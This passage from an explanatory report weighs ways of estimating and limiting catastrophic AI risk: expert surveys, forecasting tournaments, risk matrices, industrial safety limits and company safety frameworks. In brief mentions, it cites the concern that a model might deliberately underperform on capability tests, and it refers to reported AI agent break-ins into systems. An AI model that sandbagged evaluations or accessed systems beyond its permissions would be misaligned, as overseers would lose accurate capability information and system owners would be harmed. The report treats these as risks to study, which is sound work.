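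The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a number of attackers has no upper limit. The width of an expert's ranges was only weakly correlated with how far their estimates were from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. One person gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the baseline without it. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

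Consulting human experts on the other eight attacks would have been too slow and expensive, so Murray and colleagues had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented specialists. On the ransomware case, where they could compare the two, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. Its quantities were up to 70 per cent lower, and the human experts predicted a much greater rise in total risk, sometimes more than ten times the model's. The five simulated specialists agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because one model played all five. In two of the nine cases, the simulated answers implied that AI reduced the risk, in part because the model gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now.

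Such a conversion table can also go out of date quickly. Early in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20 per cent of Cybench, and by that autumn Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent. Models on sale were beginning to match rows of the table that the first panel had treated as hypothetical.

### Surveys and tournaments on AI catastrophe

Other researchers have asked directly how likely AI is to destroy humanity, without breaking the question into steps. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Respondents who were asked this question each saw one of three wordings. The median estimate was 5 per cent for the wording about AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 10 per cent for the wording that attributed the same outcome to humans' inability to control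 advanced AI.

The second answer should be lower, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a more vivid description doubled the median. The choice of average matters even more. The first wording had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high numbers.

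The estimate depends most on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a small survey at a Harvard event, found that the audience's median estimate before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times that of the researchers. However, the audience had chosen to attend, the question was slightly adapted from the first wording, and two years of AI progress separated the surveys. Experts on AI are also not necessarily experts on its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning specialists had encountered few of the basic concepts of AI safety.

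The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was an attempt to improve on a poll by having participants exchange arguments and try to change each other's minds. The 169 participants included experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record on questions that resolve within a year or two. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

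They may have argued about too many subjects at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up in April and May 2023, in which 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI concentrated on that one disagreement. The two sides still disagreed widely afterwards. Delphi and IDEA are based on the assumption that people differ partly because they lack each other's evidence or have misread the question. Here both sides had heard the arguments at length, so the remaining disagreement was about how to weigh them.

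The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the round of May and June 2026, which asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI develops:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
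|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage. The median expert put the probability of this by 2050 at 62 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 70 per cent. The two groups nearly agreed on an event of this more familiar size, though the superforecasters were more pessimistic.

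These answers also help in interpreting the 272-expert study by Saeri and colleagues. Both groups gave the smaller event a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, if it happens at all. For the experts, that implies a chance of roughly 0.62 × 0.25, or 16 per cent, by 2031. Saeri's panel gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, with a threshold of a million deaths or the same 100 billion dollars. The definitions differ, since Saeri and colleagues also counted political and other intangible harms and did not require the harm to come from a single event. Even so, most of the panel probably had in mind something much less severe than a million deaths.

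### How the forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
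| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the four AI results don't show that the AI experts were better forecasters overall. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.6 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The four AI results also amount to fewer than four separate tests, because they all have the same cause, faster progress in language models.

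Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the existing trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is a good reason to combine judgements. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend rule.

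More recent forecasts have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly right. Three-quarters of those forecasters also gave more than a 10 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes from human-level AI, so their pessimism did not prevent them from forecasting the next year well. By contrast, AI nearly reached the standing panel's year-end forecast while the panel was still being surveyed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In April 2026, the survey asked about the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time. The record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A new model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May.

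Experts and superforecasters have both raised their expectations since 2025, superforecasters by about twice as much. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### What a good record says about unprecedented events

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run forecasting accuracy and their views on long-term risk, so trusting the best short-run forecasters would not settle the dispute over extinction. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold consistently higher or lower views on long-term risk than the least accurate.

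Forecasters' track records probably help little in judging their estimates of extinction risk. Forecasters often receive a Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question can be the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 or 0. People could score extinction forecasts only if extinction didn't occur, and then a forecast of 3 per cent would score 0.03² = 0.0009 and one of 0.38 per cent about 0.00001. That difference is tiny compared with the score of 0.36 for an ordinary miss, such as saying 60 per cent for something that doesn't happen.

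A forecaster could instead build a record on many other rare events. Suppose two people assign 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent to each of a series of independent dangers. By the rule of three, about 100 questions would have to pass without a disaster before the results counted clearly against the higher forecast. Even then, the test would show only who judges that kind of danger well. Someone may be excellent at forecasting epidemics and elections, where past cases exist, but have no special skill with a technology that has no past cases.

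Short-term results are more useful for checking the inputs to a long-term forecast. A person who gave AI a 2 per cent chance of gold-medal mathematics by 2025 has good reason to revise any view of AI risk that rested on slow progress. The standing panel's experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 would be five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. If roughly the same ratio holds for the superforecasters of 2022, an error about speed could explain much of the eightfold gap between them and the experts. The rest would need another explanation, such as different views on whether governments would react to a first disaster. The panel's members disagreed on that point, and some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

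### False precision

Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to using these probabilities in public policy, see them as feelings presented as measurements. The evidence above gives their objection considerable support. Changing the wording of a question doubled the median estimate, changing who was asked multiplied it by ten, and the average from a five-person panel was a figure that none of its members held. Reporting an estimate as "21.5 per cent" implies precision that these methods don't have, and "about one in five" would be just as informative.

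Defenders of numerical estimates reply that decisions still depend on a judgement of likelihood when no number is given. Suppose a safeguard would prevent the grid attack entirely and costs 20 million dollars a year, while the attack would do 10 billion dollars of damage. Counting only the money, the safeguard pays for itself if the yearly chance of an attack exceeds 20 million ÷ 10 billion, or 1 in 500. A utility that declines to buy it acts as though the chance were lower, even if nobody has written down an estimate. Using words instead of numbers also creates ambiguity, because one reader takes "unlikely" to mean 1 in 5 and another 1 in 1,000. Murray and colleagues add that published figures let experts find the exact step on which they disagree.

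The reply is sound, but it proves less than its supporters sometimes want. A decision shows only whether somebody's probability is above or below a break-even point. The utility's refusal is consistent with a probability of 1 in 600 or 1 in a million. Some decisions don't show even that much, because a regulator who applies a fixed rule, like aviation's ban on designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, need not have any probability in mind.

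An assessor therefore needs a range and a break-even point more than a precise estimate. The four-step calculation gave a realistic range of about 0.00025 to 0.004 a year for one grid. If the safeguard cost 1 million dollars, the break-even point would be 0.0001, which is below the range, and the utility should buy it. At 100 million dollars, the break-even point would be 0.01, which is above the range, and the money would be better spent elsewhere unless preventing deaths justifies the cost. The uncertainty affects the choice only when the break-even point falls inside the range, as it would at 20 million dollars, where it is 0.002. The utility would then have a reason to pay for better evidence, such as an inspection of its defences.

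## Placing risks on a matrix and setting limits

A severity class and a likelihood band lead to a decision only if someone has settled what each combination requires. The FAA does this with coloured regions on its matrix, and an organisation that assesses AI risks could use scores. In this illustrative matrix, each step to the right means ten times as many deaths, each step up means ten times the yearly likelihood, and either step adds one to the score.

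| Chance per year | 10–99 deaths | 100–999 deaths | 1,000–9,999 deaths | 10,000–99,999 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The organisation might decide to monitor risks that score 2 or 3, reduce those that score 4 or 5 by a set date, and stop the activity if a risk scores 6 or more. It should set these rules before it places any risk on the matrix.

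The power-grid attack, with 500 deaths and a yearly likelihood of one in 1,000, falls exactly on the line between scores of 4 and 5. Both scores require the same action, so the team doesn't need to choose between them. A second login step would halve the likelihood and put the score at 4. If the utility also separated its systems and stored spare transformers, so that only one intrusion in 100 caused a long outage, the likelihood would fall to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00005 and the score to 3.

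The estimate that allowed for a common cause, one in 100 a year, is on the boundary between scores of 5 and 6. The difference matters because the activity must stop if the score is 6. The team should use the higher score until an inspection of the utility's defences shows which is correct.

### Matching the units

Likelihoods can be compared only in the same unit. Aviation's limit is one in a billion per flight hour, and the American nuclear goal is at most one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years. A year has about 8,766 hours, so the aviation limit comes to about nine in a million per year of continuous use, which is about 11 times as strict as the nuclear goal. Without the conversion, it would appear 100,000 times as strict. The aviation limit also covers only a single failure condition. With the hundred conditions that the Concorde regulators assumed, the total is nearly nine in 10,000 a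 year, which is about nine times as lenient as the nuclear goal.

The choice of unit matters even more for AI. If AI systems perform a billion tasks a day, the illustrative figure used earlier, a limit of one catastrophe per billion tasks would allow one catastrophe a day.

Even with matching units, a single cell covers a wide range of expected deaths. For example, a cell for a 1 to 10 per cent chance of 1 to 10 million deaths runs from 10,000 expected deaths (0.01 × 1 million) to 1 million (0.1 × 10 million). A team that allots its budget by cell would spend as much on a risk at the bottom of that range as on one a hundred times larger.

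### Worse than a coin toss

In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox proved that a matrix can rank risks worse than chance. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains the proof, which needs only four cells. Likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, both scales are split at 0.5, and risk is likelihood times severity. A hazard rates high if both values are above 0.5, low if both are below, and medium if only one is above. If severe hazards are rarer, likelihood might equal 0.75 minus severity. Four hazards that fit this formula come out as follows.

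| Severity | Likelihood | Rating | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.035 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

Every hazard on the line that is rated low has a risk of at least 0.125, and every hazard rated medium has a lower risk than that. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of low and medium hazards in the wrong order, while random guessing would rank half of them correctly on average.

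The condition behind the proof is common because organisations have usually already dealt with hazards that are both frequent and severe, so the severe ones that remain tend to be rare. A matrix can rank risks wrongly even without that pattern, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains in its account of Cox's argument. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which an American military standard would rate a one-ounce fuel leak that happens five times an hour as medium, and a ten-pound leak that happens once a week as high. But the smaller leak loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, which is more than five times as much.

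Cox's proof relies on multiplying likelihood by severity, the shortcut that Kaplan and Garrick rejected. A particular aversion to large accidents could justify the higher rating for the rare, severe hazard in the last row, but not for the frequent, mild hazard in the first row, which also outranks the two in the middle.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 and their own judgements of severity. The matrix ranked these infections correctly, rating two medium and ten low, and both medium risks were larger than any of the low ones. However, the largest risk rated low was about 1,000 times the smallest. To produce a wrong ranking, the researchers had to invent further hazards from a curve fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these medium, although their calculated risks were smaller than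 that of a common, mild virus rated low. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that a matrix should inform decisions without determining them.

A better-designed matrix avoids much of this problem. In the scored matrix at the start of this section, a score of 4 covers 0.01 to 1 expected deaths a year, a score of 5 covers 0.1 to 10, and a score of 6 covers 1 to 100. Neighbouring scores overlap, so a risk scored 5 can be up to ten times smaller than one scored 4. Scores two or more apart don't overlap, so the matrix can separate large risks from small ones, which is usually what a safety office with forty open hazards needs first. To rank risks with neighbouring scores, the office should compare the underlying estimates.

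Coarse bands also suit evidence this imprecise. The realistic range for the grid attack, from 0.00025 to 0.004 a year, spans a factor of 16. Splitting the bands into halves or quarters would create more boundaries to argue over without adding information.

### AI extinction on a refinery's matrix

In the December 2025 essay *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former reliability engineer at the oil company ExxonMobil placed human extinction on an industrial risk matrix. The essay is part of a series of personal essays from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to prevent the building of superintelligent AI.

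The engineer starts from refinery practice. Most competently run American oil companies would consider the top two regions of their matrix, orange and red, unacceptable. They might tolerate an orange risk while they arrange repairs, but a red one could lead them to shut down the whole plant. The largest risk they routinely accept from one source is, very roughly, a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a single death, which is about the average American's annual chance of dying in a car crash.

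The essay adds two benchmarks from outside the industry. NASA accepts up to a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, and the astronauts know the danger. During the Manhattan Project, some scientists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave if the chance was above three in a million. Compton gave that figure in a 1959 magazine interview, so hindsight may have influenced it.

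For AI, the engineer uses the median of 5 to 10 per cent from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The lower figure is about 17,000 times Compton's limit for the same outcome, and the refinery's matrix has no column for that outcome. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence might cut the risk by a factor of ten to a hundred, and that a massive investment in alignment research might cut it by another factor of ten. Starting from 5 per cent, both measures together would leave a risk of one in 20,000 at best, still about 17 times Compton's limit.

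The engineer concedes that the comparison is uneven. The survey figure is the total risk from a field, while a refinery assesses the annual risk of particular equipment. The comparison also leaves out the benefits of AI and any effect on future generations. A rough calculation can convert the survey figure to an annual risk per developer. If the 5 per cent covers the 75 years to 2100, it comes to about 1 in 1,500 a year, and if ten developers share that equally, each accounts for about 1 in 15,000. On the same assumptions, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about 1 in 200,000 a year for each developer.

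Both results are below the likelihood that a refinery accepts for one death, so the argument depends on severity. Several regulators allow an accident that kills 1,000 people at most once in a million years, and even the superforecasters' figure for the death of everyone is five times that. Correcting the units therefore greatly narrows the gap but does not close it. The survey figure is a weaker part of the argument because the answers vary so much with the wording and with who responds.

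### Limits in other industries

Other industries' limits differ in what they measure and how strict they are. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects many of them, and *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) compares several national systems.

| Setting | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States, nuclear | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
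| United States, nuclear | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 1 million per reactor-year |
| Britain, nuclear | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
| Britain, transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in 1 million |
| Netherlands, nuclear | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 1 billion a year |
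| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The acceptable likelihood of an event that kills 1,000 people is 100,000 times as high in Britain as in Switzerland. Because industrial standards differ this much, anyone setting limits for AI can find one that supports almost any conclusion.

Behrens and Özcan write that American operators have to demonstrate that they meet the core-damage figure of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own wording, which Koessler and colleagues quote, is looser. The agency uses its safety goals to judge whether nuclear plants in general need new requirements, so the goals affect general rules more than decisions about individual plants. The accident record is compatible with the figure but doesn't confirm it. At that rate, the expected number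 of core melts in about 5,000 American reactor-years is 0.5, and there was one. France has a stricter limit, presumably 1 in 100,000, though Behrens and Özcan print it as "105".

The American goals also include a limit defined relative to everyday risks. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, note that the risk of death from reactor accidents should stay below 0.1 per cent of certain other risks that Americans face. If other accidents killed 1 person in 2,000 each year (an illustrative figure), the limit would be 1 in 2 million a year. The comparison gives the public a reason for the number, which is missing when a limit is stated only as a power of ten.

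Dutch regulators allow an accident that kills ten people at a likelihood of 1 in 100,000 a year, and they divide the permitted likelihood by a hundred for each tenfold increase in deaths. The rule was not meant for accidents that kill a million people, but if extended that far it would allow one every 10¹⁵ years. Nobody could show that an AI system met that limit, so a regulator who applied the formula to such a system would in effect ban it.

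A limit also has to match the number of scenarios it covers. American rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for the total. The new rule was about as strict as the old one, since the three separate limits added up to 90 in a million. Keeping the figure of 30 for the combined risk would have accidentally made the rule three times as strict.

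British law applies ALARP to risks between its upper and lower limits. Under this rule, operators must keep adding safeguards until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For the grid attack, the second login step cuts the yearly likelihood by 0.0005. If we again value the damage and 500 deaths at 15 billion dollars in total, the benefit is 0.0005 × 15 billion = 7.5 million dollars a year. If "grossly disproportionate" means three times the benefit (another illustrative figure), the utility has to install the login step unless it costs more than 22.5 million dollars a year, and few login systems cost close to that much.

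The ALARP rule keeps operators looking for improvements after they have met a fixed limit. Critics find it vague and think it encourages excessive caution, and the British nuclear regulator has to judge each plant's case separately. The rule is also hard to apply to AI because developers would need to estimate how much a safeguard, such as a filter or a monitoring system, reduces a catastrophic risk, and they can rarely do so.

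### A limit for AI and the power-grid attack

Wasil and colleagues propose that regulators set risk limits for AI and that developers have to prove they meet them. Their illustrative limits allow a 1 in 100,000 chance of AI-enabled biological weapons, cyberattacks that threaten national security, or a widespread loss of control. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for misinformation and discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for economic shocks and an unprecedented concentration of power. Some of these numbers are hard to defend. The limit for concentration of power is a hundred times as lenient as the one for biological weapons, even though a permanent dictatorship could be among the worst outcomes on the list.

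The proposal also gives no time period for its limit of 1 in 100,000. If the limit is per year, the power-grid attack exceeds it at every estimate. The central estimate of one in 1,000 is 100 times the limit, the low end of the realistic range (0.00025) is 25 times the limit, and the extreme low estimate (about 0.00006) is six times the limit. A regulator using this limit could therefore conclude that the risk was too high without a better estimate.

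The conclusion depends on the limit's unit of time. A limit of 1 in 100,000 *per day* would be about 1 in 270 per year, close to the top of the realistic range, so most of the range would be acceptable. Applying the limit to a period longer than a year would strengthen the conclusion, because an attack is more likely over five years than over one.

Better defences could bring the risk to a single grid down to the limit. In the earlier network model, a strongly defended grid had a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. But a developer sells the same agent everywhere, and even if all 200 regional grids were that well defended, the chance of an attack on at least one of them would be about 1 in 500 a year. Whoever sets the limit has to decide whether it applies to one grid or to everything that one AI model makes possible. The total is the relevant figure for the developer's decision to release the model.

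### Why companies use capability thresholds

AI companies have mostly set capability thresholds rather than limits on risk. These thresholds are levels of ability at which the companies promise to add safeguards or halt. For example, a developer might require stronger protection once a model can break into a simulated industrial control system without human help. The developer can test for this ability in a few days, whereas an estimate of deaths from such attacks also depends on how many criminals would try, how well utilities defend themselves and how quickly power returns.

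Koessler and colleagues compare capability thresholds with thresholds based on training compute and on risk. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, even in advance, but it is a poor indicator of danger, so they would use it only to pick out models for closer examination. Risk is what people ultimately care about, but estimates of it are unreliable. Capability is a better indicator of danger than computing power and can be estimated more reliably than risk. They recommend that companies set limits on risk, derive capability thresholds from those limits, and rely mainly on the thresholds for everyday decisions.

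The grid calculation shows how that derivation could work. Suppose the limit for one grid is 1 in 2,000 a year. The factors other than the intrusion multiply to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the chance of a successful intrusion must not exceed 0.0005 ÷ 0.01 = 5 per cent. The developer then asks experts which test result corresponds to a 5 per cent chance and puts the threshold there. If criminals become twice as active, the permitted chance halves and the developer has to lower the threshold, even though the model hasn't changed. A company that never wrote down the calculation would have no reason to notice that its threshold was now too high.

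There are good arguments for stating a limit on risk. Such a limit applies to the harm itself, so a company can't meet it by guarding against an AI ability that turns out not to matter. Measuring risk in deaths or dollars also allows different dangers to be compared, while separate thresholds for hacking and biology may unintentionally allow quite different levels of danger. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to decide that an uncomfortable estimate is acceptable after all. Companies also remain free to find cheaper or better safeguards, which a rule prescribing particular measures might discourage.

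The main argument against such limits is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, partly because the necessary information is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have intelligence on attackers. General-purpose AI also has so many uses that a developer can't be responsible for every consequence, although the limits could cover direct harm from misuse and exclude, say, job losses. Koessler and colleagues also accept that deciding how much risk to tolerate involves disputed values, but they reply that companies already make that decision, without stating it, whenever they release a model.

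Limits also give companies a motive to produce low estimates. This is a serious problem because halving each of four uncertain factors lowers the result sixteenfold, and each change may look reasonable on its own. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate each step, so that no one assessor can skew the result, and letting regulators make their own estimates. Companies can also manipulate a capability threshold by choosing an easy test or trying less hard to bring out what the model can do, but outsiders with access to the model can repeat a test.

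The choice of baseline can also lower the figure. Where a danger existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the absolute increase in risk that AI causes, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks. But if ten companies release equally capable models, each can say that its own model adds almost no risk beyond that from the other nine. A regulator can prevent this by setting the baseline at the level of risk without any of the models.

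These objections justify caution when an estimate is close to a limit. They are weaker when the estimate's whole range is on one side of the limit, as in the grid example. A company could therefore use capability thresholds for ordinary decisions and use a risk limit to check whether those thresholds are set at the right level.

### What the companies' frameworks require

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each dangerous capability it tracks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a model with High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model with Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development.

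OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports that the company could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the upper threshold, Critical, in cybersecurity, based on tests and expert assessments. Acting when a capability can't be ruled out is cautious, because the company doesn't wait for proof. But this trigger doesn't involve estimating how likely an attack is or how many people it would hurt, so a utility could not use the announcement to update its own estimates of either.

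Anthropic has moved away from fixed thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy matched capability levels with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0 (24 February 2026) dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety work, and risk reports with outside review.

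A company can meet a roadmap goal while the risk from its models rises, so these goals don't work as limits. For example, one goal that Anthropic recorded as complete in April was an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. The risk reports could do more to limit risk if the company states in them how large it thinks the remaining risk is and outside reviewers can challenge the figure.

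Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It sets each one by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities these require. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, which the company has since revised, a model that reaches a level needs a safety case (a structured argument that it is safe enough), which a company body must approve before general release.

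Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five company frameworks, including that one and earlier versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. They found that none stated how much risk the company would accept once its safeguards were in place, or described a process for estimating that risk. They also object that tests show only the least a model can do. A result below the threshold doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because it may do better with other tools or further training, or may have deliberately done badly in the test.

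Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numbers even if the numbers are guesses, while Koessler and colleagues fear that weak estimates will have too much influence. The two positions are compatible if a company publishes a range with its reasons and doesn't base its decision on the estimate alone. Outsiders, who can now see only that a company considers its safeguards sufficient, could then see which step of the company's reasoning they disagree with.

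### Official rules

Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and companies have to show that they comply. For advanced AI, governments have so far left most of that decision to the companies. The laws in California and New York require developers to publish a framework but don't set a maximum probability for a catastrophe.

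Companies may follow the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the code must define measurable tiers for each major risk. The tiers must be based on what a model can do, though the company may add estimates of risk, and at least one tier must lie above the model's present level. The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and it must leave a margin for error. The code makes capability thresholds part of an official scheme, but each company chooses where to set them.

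The US federal government relies on voluntary promises. In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House had finished a separate voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

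The accord gained deadlines in December. By the end of 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying they are meant partly to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording fits the break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed over the summer, and it would also cover an agent that damaged a power grid while pursuing some other task. It fits less well when criminals deliberately direct an agent at a grid.

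The companies set the minimum standards themselves, and the government sets no common limit. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor will be able to check whether a company meets its own standard, but will have no official figure for judging whether that standard is strict enough.

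## Checking whether the borrowed methods fit AI

Even when a developer's risk estimate is below the limit, an auditor still has to ask whether the method behind it works for AI. The industrial methods rest on five assumptions: a design stays stable long enough for people to learn from using it, the system divides into parts with known failure rates, engineers can list the ways it can fail, failures are visible, and nobody adapts to defeat the safeguards. The auditor can check each assumption separately, and most of the checks need only records or tests that the developer could produce anyway.

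### The design stays stable

Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that airliners are so safe because manufacturers keep building nearly the same aircraft, airlines fly it for decades, and investigators trace accidents to causes that designers can remove. He argues that the official calculations do not explain this safety, because tests and models cannot capture everything that might happen in a billion flight hours. After two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress had cracked the metal at the corners of the rectangular windows, which pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Manufacturers also adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades, although both promised to save fuel.

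Concorde broke with this tradition. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, compared with 232 million for the Boeing 737. One crashed near Paris in July 2000, and Downer concludes that the design was about ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. A single crash is weak evidence, since the true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 2 million flights to 1 in 9,000. The crash-free record before then was also weak evidence, because by the rule of three it ruled out only rates above about 1 in 17,000 flights.

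Nuclear power has less operating experience. In 2011 the world had about 400 working reactors of several types, and builders had adapted even similar ones to local earthquake and flood risks. If all 400 had run for 60 years without an accident, the upper bound on the accident rate would be about 1 in 8,000 reactor-years. That nearly meets the American goal for core damage but is 125 times the goal for large releases of radioactivity.

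AI developers gather experience quickly, but it soon becomes outdated. At the illustrative rate of a billion tasks a day, a model completes as many tasks in four seconds as Concorde ever made flights. The developer soon knows how often the model makes everyday mistakes, but within months it may release a successor with new abilities, and customers will connect it to new tools. A developer can learn little about an agent that can break into a control system from years of experience with agents that could not. For *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, Hayes and Skogstad (2025) interviewed ten specialists in aviation safety or AI, one of whom worried that new versions would keep arriving before anyone had assessed how the last one performed in real life.

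To check whether a previous model's record still applies to a new model, a developer can use it to predict the range of results on a fixed set of safety tests before running them. If the new model's results fall outside that range, the old record is a poor guide and the risk estimate needs new evidence. The developer can also follow aviation's cautious approach by giving the new model only the tools and permissions the old one had, then adding others one at a time.

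Downer notes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that regulators can demand more scrutiny for new aircraft than for "light modifications" but cannot perfectly define the difference. The line between a new AI model and an update is also open to interpretation, so a company can call a much more capable model an update.

### The system divides into parts with known failure rates

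Engineers use the failure rates of a system's parts to calculate how often the whole system fails, as in the pump and valve examples. They get those rates from tests and service records.

Even in aviation, these tests involve judgement. Engineers check whether an engine can survive hitting birds by firing birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but experts still dispute which birds to use, how many to fire, and how fast. A spare engine meant to make an aircraft safer can also endanger it by exploding. Safety calculations have nevertheless agreed with the service record of most airliners, and Downer attributes this agreement to the long history of similar designs.

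A trained AI model has no parts comparable to those of an aircraft. Touzet and colleagues explain that an aircraft maker assembles components that people designed and can examine one by one, whereas AI developers fit billions or trillions of numbers to data. Engineers can't look up a failure rate for the part of a model that refuses to help criminals, as they can for a valve, because there may be no such part.

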